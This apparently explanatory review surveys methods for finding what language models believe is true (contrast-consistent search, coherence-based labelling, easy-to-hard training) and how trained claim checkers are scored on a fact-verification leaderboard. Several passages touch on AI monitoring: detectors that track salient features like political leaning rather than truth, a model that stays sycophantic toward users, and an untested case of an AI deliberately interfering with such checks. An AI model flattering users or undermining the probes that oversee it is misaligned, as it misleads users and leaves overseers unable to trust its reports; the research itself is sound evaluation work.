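However, the lens searches for certain words, so a low count does not prove that the model believes the fact. When a user told the model twice that it was wrong, it gave up the false fact more often than models trained on documents about that fact alone. The fact in the tag had evidently not replaced everything the model had learned about the subject, even though the lens found almost no sign of doubt. Sutradhar and Roger also expect false beliefs to be harder to install in more capable models, which have stronger prior knowledge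 and can more easily notice the conflict.

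## Can a model learn the distinction without being told which statements are true?

Fine-tuning on labeled statements and supervised truth probes both need labels from people who know which statements are true. For hard questions, such people may be scarce or may not exist. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, mention physics problems so specialized that PhD holders and students get as many as 40% of them wrong. A model trained on labels from such experts may learn what they believe, including their errors.

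Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, argue that a model rewarded for answers that look right can learn to make errors its evaluators don't notice. They attribute this problem to the training objective and think larger models alone won't solve it. They instead searched for knowledge the model already had, without using truth labels. This approach can therefore elicit only what the model knows.

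### A statement and its negation

The method that Burns and colleagues proposed, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a yes-or-no question can't have both answers. For "Are cats mammals?", they append "Yes" to make one text and "No" to make another, and record the model's activations at the end of each. The most obvious difference between the two recordings is the final word. To remove it, they subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" recording, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each recording into a probability that the text is true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimize

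loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term penalizes uncertainty. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the loss is 0.25. With 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.01, and with 0.9 and 0.8, which contradict each other, it is 1.13. The final score for "Yes" is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻.

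Swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so a probe that gets every question wrong has the same loss as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues considered the probe's answers both as given and reversed, and reported whichever version was more accurate on the test set. Choosing between the two uses a single yes-or-no fact from the answer key, though they describe a way to do without it in principle.

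"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on ten datasets, including movie reviews and questions about a passage. Averaged over five models, the models' own answers were 62.8% accurate. Moving the threshold so that half the answers were positive raised this to 67.2%, CCS reached 71.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. A better threshold accounts for about half of CCS's improvement over the raw answers. CCS was also less affected by a misleading prompt. When the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. Most of the other models were not misled by the prompt.

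Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that nothing in the loss is specific to truth. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, by outputting *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when the property holds and the reverse when it doesn't. The loss is then zero, because the probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a property or that a linear probe can express it. Both depend on which features are prominent in the activations.

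Farquhar and colleagues added a prominent feature to a set of prompts about movie reviews by ending half of them, chosen at random, with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". CCS and two standard clustering methods fell to 50% accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to detect the two words, some of them perfectly. Only the random starting weights determined which probes did this. When the prompt said what a character called Alice thought of each review, the methods predicted Alice's opinion. When every prompt instead included the same general description of her views, almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on texts about companies.

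Most of the benefit of CCS seems to come from the contrasting pairs, and the consistency loss may add little. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Emmons, who found that principal component analysis (PCA), which simply takes the direction in which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most, performs 97% to 98% as well as CCS.

### Consistency among several statements

A model that rates a false statement as true and its negation as false is consistent about that pair, but it can still contradict other statements it rates as true. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) uses such contradictions to decide which statements a model should train on. The model first generates some claims, called seeds. For each seed, it generates statements that would follow from it and statements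 that would contradict it, and estimates the probability that each one is true. A program then finds the most probable set of true-or-false labels that is logically consistent, and the model trains on those labels.

Suppose the model generates the seed statement "Meiji was the last emperor of Japan" and gives it a 0.6 probability of being true. It gives 0.2 to an implication, "Japan has had no emperor since Meiji", and 0.9 to a contradiction, "Taishō succeeded Meiji as emperor". If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the seed is false, the implication can be false and the contradiction true, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The second probability is higher, so the program marks the seed false, even though the model gave it a 0.6 probability of being true.

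Akyürek and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B on CREAK, a set of claims about people, places and things. Accuracy was 71.7% with a four-example prompt, 83.5% after training without labels, and 77.5% after the same training without the consistency step. The trained models' accuracy varied by about three points between runs, so it is uncertain how much the consistency step helped. Fine-tuning on 20 correctly labeled claims gave 77.2%.

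Results on a further 250 pairs, each with one true and one false claim, suggest that most of the gain came from better discrimination rather than a shifted threshold. The share of pairs in which the model called both claims true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%, and the published figures imply that the share it called both false rose from 18.4% to 27.6%. Both changes could occur if the model had only become readier to say "false", but the figures also imply that the true-negative rate rose from 55% to 77% while the true-positive rate fell only from 71% to 69%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC increased from about 0.69 to 0.81.

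Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the method improves the answer to a question under two conditions. The model's answers to related seed questions must be right with at least some probability *p*, and seeing a correct related answer must multiply the chance of a correct answer by at least 1/*p* on average. If the seed answers are right 80% of the time, for example, the chance must rise by a factor of at least 1.25. Both conditions can fail when the model has a set of mistaken beliefs that support each other, and the team warns that training may perpetuate hallucinations in some domains.

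### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, extended the idea to an entire dataset. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for labels that fit together as examples of one concept, and then fine-tunes the model on them. It scores a set of labeled examples *D* as follows:

*U*(*D*) = α · Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all other labeled examples) − *I*(*D*)

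The sum measures mutual predictability. For each claim *x*ᵢ, the program puts all the other claims and their labels in the prompt and records the probability that a base model assigns to the label *y*ᵢ. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labeled "True". α sets the balance between mutual predictability and the contradiction count, and starts at 50.

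The example uses three claims: (A) 17 + 25 = 42, (B) 17 + 25 = 32, and (C) 8 × 6 = 48. A and B can't both be true. The probabilities in the table are invented to show how the score works.

| Labels for A, B, C | Probability of each label given the other two | Sum of logs | *I*(*D*) | *U*(*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True | 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | −0.55 | 0 | −27.6 |
| True, True, True | 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 | −0.90 | 2 | −47.2 |
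| False, False, False | 0.4, 0.9, 0.4 | −1.94 | 0 | −96.9 |
| False, True, False | 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | −3.04 | 0 | −151.8 |

The method selects the correct labels because the model can easily predict each one after seeing the others. The inverted labels are just as logically consistent, but they don't correspond to a concept that is natural to the model. Telling the two apart is the main advance over CCS, whose loss can't distinguish a set of labels from its reverse.

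The contradiction lowers the all-true row's score by only 2 points, one for each direction in which the formula counts the pair. If the model had given B's label a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the all-true row would have had the highest score, at −23.7. Giving every statement the same label makes the labels very predictable. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing *U* alone left many contradictions, so their program repairs contradictions directly.

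Trying every combination is impossible with thousands of claims, so ICM uses a search modeled on simulated annealing:

1. The program gives random labels to a few claims, usually eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim, preferring those with a logical connection to claims that already have labels. It may also pick a labeled claim, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
3. It gives this claim the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
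4. If the label contradicts an existing one, it compares the consistent options for the two claims and chooses the one with the highest *U*.
5. It keeps the change if *U* has risen. If *U* has fallen by an amount *d*, it keeps the change with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

Each label adds the logarithm of its probability to the score, and that logarithm is negative. With α at 50, a new label with a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3 points unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. The program would accept a drop of that size 59% of the time at the first step, but less than 2% of the time after 1,000 steps. If it rejects too many labels, the researchers lower α to 20 or 30.

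### How close does it come to true labels?

Wen and colleagues compared ICM with other sources of labels using Llama 3 base models.

| Task | Prompting only | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to TruthfulQA | about 60% | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | about 48% | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
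| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | about 65% | not reported | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

Five human annotators were only 60% accurate on author gender. That figure is rough because it comes from 100 test pairs, but the 20-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The method is meant for cases like this, where the model performs better than the people who would supervise it. Wen and colleagues also tested labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and these worked worse. ICM's labels probably follow what the model already represents as correct, including its mistakes.

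To show the method's limits, the team built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They had Claude write pairs of poems and defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had to pick the better poem without any hint of this rule, and ICM did no better than guessing. Coherence cannot reveal an arbitrary rule that people have not shared with the model. ICM finds concepts that are prominent to the model, so it can find truth only if truth is one of them.

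In January 2026 Shrivastava and colleagues tested which parts of ICM matter. One simple substitute was bootstrapping, in which the model labels some claims without examples, uses those labels as examples in the next round's prompt, and repeats. Two rounds came close to the published ICM results. On GSM8K, fine-tuning the model on its own first guesses, after correcting contradictions, almost matched fine-tuning on true labels.

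Four randomly labeled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA, presumably by showing the model the format of the task. On GSM8K, random labels raised accuracy only to about 61%, compared with 68% for 16 true labels. The baseline for author gender was also higher in their tests, at about 75% with no training and 78% with true labels. A method therefore needed to gain only three points to match true labels, compared with about 15 in the tests by Wen and colleagues. Some of the ICM results on TruthfulQA may also come from label leakage.

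Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the search itself, even with the official code and settings. When the task was to choose the more helpful of two answers, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the program had labeled all 256 examples. When the task was to identify an author's gender, it peaked at 65% and fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the drop, but finding the peak requires the true labels. The search is also slow, because each step recalculates the probability of every existing label. Labeling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours, whereas bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

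When the team used over ten times as much training data, fine-tuning on true labels improved by about 10 points. The label-free methods they tested at this scale, which did not include ICM, improved less (mostly not at all) or fell to between 50% and 55%. One would expect this pattern from elicitation, because a few hundred examples are enough to show the model which concept to apply, and after that only outside information can correct its errors.

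*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of where the improvement comes from. The theory starts with the probability that a pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers, which is the probability of the first answer times that of the second given the first, and so on. Maximizing this product is the same as choosing the answers with the shortest description, since an outcome with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits to describe and one with 1/1,024 takes ten. Bootstrapping approximates this procedure, and ICM uses a close variant in which each label depends on all the others.

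On this account, the supervision comes from the pretraining text. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods of this type, a prior close to the real source of correct answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. The guarantee is weak when the prior is poor. If a mistake is common in the training text and fits well with other common mistakes, the shortest description of the answers will include it.

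### When something else is more prominent than truth

The benchmarks in these studies were convenient because they contained roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, every claim had a definite answer, and no other feature competed with truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues removed these conveniences one at a time in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026). They tested CCS, PCA, bootstrapping and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models, but not the full ICM search.

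In one test, each prompt contained a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. Adding a sentence that attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, again at random, changed most results by less than five points, and changing the tense of one solution changed most by less than two. The professor's opinion was evidently more salient than punctuation or tense.

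*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a fix for this weakness in CCS. The method sorts the activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average, which should remove any feature that divides the clusters. When Canavan and colleagues tried it on the problems with a professor, it made no appreciable difference.

One test used politicians' statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with nothing artificial added. Although the prompt included the question of whether each statement was factually correct, nearly every method's verdicts matched whether the statement was left-wing more closely than whether it was correct. The only exceptions were some combinations of PCA probes. A user could easily miss this problem because the verdicts would be confident and follow a clear pattern.

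Unbalanced data is a problem whenever falsehoods or threats are rare. If every solution in the training set is correct, the version ending in "True" is always the true one, so when CCS subtracts the average for "True", it removes the information about truth along with the word. CCS and PCA both did significantly worse on such a set than on balanced data. By the same argument, a set with only incorrect solutions should also cause problems, but both methods did at least as well on it as on balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues found surprising and could not explain.

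A more realistic version used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A monitor for rare attacks would normally have to work with data like this.

For the last test, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give extreme scores to the solutions and middling ones to the opinions, which are neither true nor false. They measured what share of the total variance in the scores came from the spread among the mathematics scores. A share near 100% is ideal, and identical score distributions for mathematics and politics would give 50%. Some methods ranked the solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none reached a share of 60%.

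The team's blog post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), explains how some of the methods went wrong. Some learned to separate mathematics from politics rather than true from false. Bootstrapping labeled all the politically liberal answers correct. A slight initial lean toward those answers may have been enough to cause this, because each round uses the previous round's labels as examples.

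### Borrowing labels from easier questions

People can't check every hard question, but they can usually check easier ones in the same field. In easy-to-hard training, a model trains only on the easy questions, in the hope that it will apply the same standard to the hard ones. Hase and colleagues measured its success with this ratio:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

If a model's accuracy on hard questions is 50% without training on any questions, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the easy training has recovered 80% of the gap. In experiments with science, trivia and mathematics questions, easy training usually recovered between 70% and 100%. Easy questions were sometimes the better choice even when hard ones were available, because they are cheaper to collect and have fewer wrong labels. Performance could begin to decline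 when the test questions were much harder than the training questions.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They estimated each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. They then sorted each of six datasets into ten levels and trained models on one level at a time. Training helped most at neighboring levels, and at distant levels it could make a model perform worse than before.

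The two studies partly disagree because they mostly mean different things by "hard". Kordi and colleagues found almost no correlation between difficulty for models and most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. A set of questions that are hard for people therefore includes many that are easy for a model, which makes easy-to-hard training look better. Human difficulty is still the relevant measure for predicting which questions will lack labels, because people can't label the questions that are too hard for them. But whether the training works on those questions depends on how hard they are for the model. Both studies measured how well models answer questions, and the results may not carry over to judging whether an answer is true.

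The evidence for truth probes is mixed. Poulis and colleagues found that their probes for simple facts did poorly on counting tasks with every prompt wording they tried. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons. On the malware test, it had an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, better than any method that learned from the mostly safe sequences, because the scarcity of attacks did not affect its training data. With the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 on balanced data. Politics also misled the probe, and it was overconfident about opinions. Number comparisons may be a poor choice of easy question, because Garg found that their wording alone is almost enough to predict the answers.

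Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they trained a probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions and on true labels for the easy ones. They hoped that the hard questions would bring out the salient concepts and the easy labels would eliminate the wrong ones. Second, they combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, in case at least some tracked the right concept. In one version, each new probe counted positively if it agreed with the group so far on more than half of the examples, and negatively otherwise. In another, probes that did well on the easy questions got more weight, so that a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on them counted about 20 times as much as one with 0.6.

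Combinations of PCA probes overcame the political bias on the PolitiFact statements. But they failed on a similar test, where the task was to identify sexually explicit comments and toxicity was the more salient feature. Neither remedy solved the problem of unanswerable questions. Both sometimes helped, but the results give users no way to predict when.

Another way to handle bad labels is to keep them and describe their flaws to the model. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model for judging a user's answers to one-digit additions. The reward for wrongly agreeing with the user varied, and the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. They then tested the model with a description it had never seen in training, of an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. On average, it accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with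 47.9% after ordinary training on the same rewards. Six of the nine runs worked well, but in the other three the model stayed sycophantic. Ignorance is unlikely to explain the errors because the sums were so easy. The method requires someone to know how the labels are flawed, which is difficult for questions that people can't check.

### Why failures could go unnoticed

A developer who trains on labels can hold some back and measure the error on them. Without labels, the developer can't run this check, and the quantities that label-free methods optimize can't replace it. CCS can reach the same loss by tracking Alice's opinion as by tracking truth. A high *U* shows that the labels fit together according to the model, but labels that sort statements into "liberal" and "conservative" can also fit together very well.

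Published results also involve more help from labels than a real user would have. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer for their probes by its accuracy on GSM8K. For the unsupervised probes, they also chose whether a high score meant "true" or "false" by which gave the higher AUROC. A user who made the wrong choice would get an AUROC of 0.13 instead of 0.87. Wen and colleagues gave CCS the same advantages, and it still reached only 63% on TruthfulQA.

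Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice. A detector that had learned something other than truth could pass every standard benchmark and stay in use until a serious failure exposed it. Canavan and colleagues also did not test the method on an AI system that deliberately interferes with it.

A developer can run some checks without truth labels. One is to add a random word or an invented expert's opinion to the prompts, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and see whether the verdicts depend on it. Another is to compare the verdicts with the political leaning of the statements, which people can label. But such checks only cover features that someone has thought of.

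## How well do trained checkers judge claims against evidence?

An evidence checker judges whether a document supports a claim, so the document can supply knowledge that the model lacks. For example, a checker given a train timetable can judge a claim about when the last train leaves, even if the model wasn't trained on that information. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which introduces a public ranking of such checkers, calls this grounded factuality.

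A claim can fail a check against evidence by contradicting the evidence or by going beyond it. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news report that Apple's shares had reached a record high after strong international sales. A claim that the shares fell contradicts the report, while a claim that demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets drove the rise goes beyond it but may well be true. Most checkers label both claims "unsupported", so that label is a weaker verdict than "false".

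### From one long answer to a score

Chatbot answers usually contain many claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023, *FActScore*) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Their method splits an answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checks whether Wikipedia supports each one. The score is the share of supported facts, averaged over the questions the model answered.

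Two later methods search the web instead. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) originally used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google Search, according to *HalluLens* (2025). *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduced a method that extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute.

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1910. The second prize cemented her reputation abroad. Her notebooks are like sleeping dragons." A pipeline of this kind might give these verdicts.

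| Extracted claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | Supported | |
| Curie was born in 1867 | Supported | |
| Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903 | Supported | |
| Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1910 | Unsupported | The year was 1911 |
| Curie's second prize cemented her reputation abroad | Unsupported | No search result makes the connection |
| Curie's notebooks are like sleeping dragons | Unsupported | It is a figure of speech |

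FActScore would give this answer 3/6, or 50%. VeriScore would exclude the claim about dragons and give it 3/5, or 60%, although only one of the six claims is false.

Mistakes can arise as soon as the program splits the text into claims. FActScore leaves pronouns and similar references unresolved, so it may try to verify "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without identifying the film. SAFE rewrites each claim to make sense by itself and then discards those it classifies as irrelevant. Song and colleagues found that it discarded some claims worth checking and kept others that were not, such as "3.2 is a number". It also turned one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, so a single mistake could count several times. To avoid these problems, VeriScore processes each sentence together with its neighbors. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

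Retrieval can fail even when the claim is clear. FActScore checks claims against one Wikipedia page, and an actor's page rarely names the director of each film. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three people with full internet access check 786 facts from biographies. FActScore matched the majority verdict on 70% of the facts and SAFE on 84%. Their own method, BAFE, reached 89% by trying Wikipedia first and running one Google search for whatever Wikipedia did not support. SAFE runs five searches per fact by default and took 28 minutes per answer, but many of its search results were duplicates or distracting.

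Agreement rates, like plain accuracy, overstate how well a checker separates true claims from false ones when most of the claims are true. BAFE rated 90% to 95% of the facts in GPT-4o's biographies as correct.

Search results also leave many claims undecided. Song and colleagues asked annotators to judge 320 claims from model answers using up to ten search results per claim. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, and were inconclusive for 135. For example, the pipeline failed to verify that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. The claim may be correct, but no search result mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers. A low score on such text therefore mostly reflects missing evidence rather than false statements.

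In the judging step, a checker can get the total right and the individual verdicts wrong. Human annotators gave ChatGPT's biographies a FActScore of 58%. ChatGPT itself, asked whether each fact was true without any passages from Wikipedia, accepted 90%. With retrieved passages the estimate fell to 65%. A combination of a small LLaMA model and a second scoring method came within half a point of the human figure, even though ChatGPT was better on individual facts, because the combination's errors in the two directions cancelled out. In general,

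estimated score = *s* × TPR + (1 − *s*) × (1 − TNR)

where *s* is the real share of supported facts. If *s* is 0.58, a judge that wrongly rejects 20% of the supported facts and wrongly accepts about 28% of the unsupported ones will produce exactly the right score. That is good enough for ranking chatbots but not for telling a reader which sentence to distrust.

The last step is adding up the verdicts, and here FActScore counts all facts equally and ignores omissions. SAFE and VeriScore use a score called F1@K that also rewards coverage. If an answer has *n* claims, of which *S* are supported, then

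precision *P* = *S*/*n*, recall *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1), and F1@K = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

*K* is the number of supported claims an answer needs to count as complete. VeriScore sets it to the median number of claims per answer across all the models. With *K* = 6, the Curie answer has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.5 and an F1@K of 0.55. An answer that gave only her birthplace would have a precision of 1 but an F1@K of 0.29.

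This corrects precision's bias toward short responses but introduces a bias toward long ones. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 43.5 and an earlier version 56.0, a difference Song and colleagues attribute to the later version writing about half as many sentences. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for longer biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500, mainly because the model had already used the facts it could state most reliably. A change in either score can therefore come from a change in length.

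These methods are still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, reports VeriScore results with GPT-5 as the judge.

### Training a small checker on invented errors

Checking one biography can require over a hundred comparisons between a fact and a passage, so researchers have tried to replace large models with small checkers that cost less to run. Developers also use such checkers to provide rewards in training, which requires even more comparisons. The main obstacle is a shortage of data for training the checkers, because collecting real errors and having people label them is slow.

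*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a way to generate training data that starts by splitting a human-written claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For example, "Ana Ruiz founded the museum" and "Ruiz worked as a surgeon for thirty years" together support "The museum's founder was a doctor". GPT-4 then writes a document that includes both sentences, which serves as a supported example. Leaving out one of the sentences produces a document that no longer supports the claim, and a further check removes cases where the fact still follows from something else.

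A second procedure starts with real documents. GPT-4 summarizes a passage in one sentence, and the program then deletes the passage's sentences one at a time and checks which facts in the summary lose their support. Because the same claim appears as both supported and unsupported, a model can't learn to recognize unsupported claims from their wording alone, which is what the classifiers trained on TruthfulQA did. A model can still use length as a clue, since a claim that combines several facts is more likely to include the one whose evidence is missing.

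The two procedures produced about 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 from an existing dataset and fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter model on the combined set with standard cross-entropy loss. On ten datasets of human-labeled claims, the model's average balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for an earlier specialized checker trained on 4.7 million examples. Checking the whole test set cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

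Splitting claims into atomic facts barely changed GPT-4's accuracy on these datasets, lowered the small model's by 1.4 points, and made checking two to four times as expensive. Splitting may still be necessary for finding the right evidence, and it shows which part of a sentence is wrong.

### Checkers that reason before they answer

The original MiniCheck model gives a score without an explanation. HalluGuard, a checker with 4 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict and a justification based on the document. Its training data is also synthetic. Bergeron and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite 86,024 web documents in various styles and generate one claim for each, half of them supported.

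The training method also differed. For each claim, a large Qwen model and a very small one each wrote an analysis, and the researchers treated the large model's analysis as the better one. They kept a pair only if the large model's verdict matched the intended label and two other models chose its analysis over the small model's, which left 75,360 pairs. They then trained Qwen3-4B to make the better analysis more probable, both on its own and relative to the worse one.

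On the ten datasets plus an eleventh, average balanced accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.7%. The large Qwen model that had provided the good examples scored 77.6%. Accuracy rose 11 points on sentences from Wikipedia and 9 on answers from search engines, but fell 4 on summaries of news articles. When the researchers turned off the written reasoning, the average dropped to 67.6%, below the original model's 73.8% with reasoning.

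HalluGuard was trained only on examples with written reasoning, so turning the reasoning off put it in an unfamiliar situation. Its result therefore doesn't show that checkers in general need to reason in writing. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters both to answer directly and to reason first, and found no difference in accuracy. More demanding training data did help. Adding 25,200 examples in which the evidence was spread over several documents raised the model's macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover, a test of this kind of claim.

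A checker can have good balanced accuracy and still be wrong about most of the claims it flags. On RAGTruth, a dataset of chatbot answers based on retrieved documents, the HalluGuard checker accepted 91% of the supported claims and flagged 78% of the unsupported ones. But because unsupported claims were rare, only 984 of the 2,380 claims it flagged (41%) were unsupported.

### The leaderboard in November 2026

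LLM-AggreFact combines RAGTruth with the ten datasets from the *MiniCheck* paper. Its test set has 29,320 human-labeled claims, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the balanced accuracies on the eleven datasets. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) compared their system with the published results as of November 15. The table shows their figures alongside the GPT-4 figures from the *MiniCheck* paper. The highest-ranked single model is nimble-v4-max.

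| Dataset | Source of the claims | GPT-4, 2024 | nimble-v4-max, 2026 | GauntletScore, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | 66.7 | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| AggreFact-XSum | News summaries of one sentence | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Summaries of interviews | 71.4 | 73.3 | 74.7 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Summaries of meetings | 79.9 | 82.4 | 80.4 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with citations | 80.4 | 87.1 | 81.9 |
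| REVEAL | Steps in models' written reasoning | 87.8 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from search engines | 67.6 | 75.9 | 77.5 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Facts from chatbot answers | 79.9 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to questions from experts | 59.2 | 60.4 | 60.0 |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 83.1 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| RAGTruth | Answers based on retrieved documents | – | 90.5 | 87.8 |
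| Average of the first ten | | 75.3 | 78.4 | 78.7 |
| Average of all eleven | | – | 79.5 | 79.5 |

On the ten original datasets, the best single model scores about three points higher than the early-2024 version of GPT-4, and two-thirds of that gain comes from WiCE, ClaimVerify and LFQA. On all eleven datasets, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck had already reached 77.4% in 2024, two points below the current leader. The four models behind the leader score between 78.5% and 79.0%. Scores have risen little over this period, even though language models improved greatly at many other tasks.

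Scores on ExpertQA have practically stopped improving. The six highest-ranked models score between 59.0% and 60.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 60.9%.

The leading single models are "decision models", which assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson describe, combines three models. Two commercial decision models check every claim, a general-purpose model checks most of them, and evidence against a claim counts only if two of the models agree on it. GauntletScore scores 79.51% (95% confidence interval 78.47% to 80.53%), so it is statistically indistinguishable from nimble-v4-max at 79.45%. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so a different verdict on one of them would change the overall average by 0.08 points, more than the 0.06-point gap between the two systems.

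The top five models come from companies (Bespoke Labs, Cloudflare, Perplexity, TypeSafe and Liquid AI). Hobbs and Hinson founded and own shares in Genstrata, which sells GauntletScore. They froze the system before running the test and released its verdict on every claim, so anyone can recalculate the score. But nobody else can rerun the system, because the code, the prompts and the identities of the readers are secret.

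### Equal accuracy with different errors

Hobbs and Hinson also tested each reader alone on a sample of 2,992 claims, with 272 from each dataset.

| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

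Readers A and C are only a point apart in balanced accuracy but make different kinds of mistakes. In a report with 900 supported claims and 100 unsupported ones, Reader A would catch 68 of the unsupported claims and wrongly flag 95 supported ones. Reader C would catch 80 but wrongly flag 183. An editor who most wants to avoid missing errors would choose Reader C, and one with little time to investigate false alarms would choose Reader A.

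Different thresholds could explain most of this difference. If the scores of supported and unsupported claims follow bell curves of equal width, the rates in the table correspond to an AUROC of 0.88 or 0.89 for all four checkers. Under the same assumption, a stricter threshold would raise Reader A's balanced accuracy to about 80.5%, matching the three readers combined. These estimates are rough because the rates are averages over eleven datasets, but they suggest that combining the readers mainly produced a better threshold.

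The combination does seem to help more on one kind of text, CNN summaries, where one wrong detail often sits among several correct sentences. On AggreFact-CNN it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims, compared with 21 for Reader A. GauntletScore got 15 of these summaries right that Reader A got wrong, eight of them because it had checked the summary sentence by sentence. Splitting may therefore be worth doing when a claim is several sentences long, although it made little difference to GPT-4 in 2024. With so few unsupported claims, though, the confidence interval for the CNN score is wide, from 69.8% to 83.0%.

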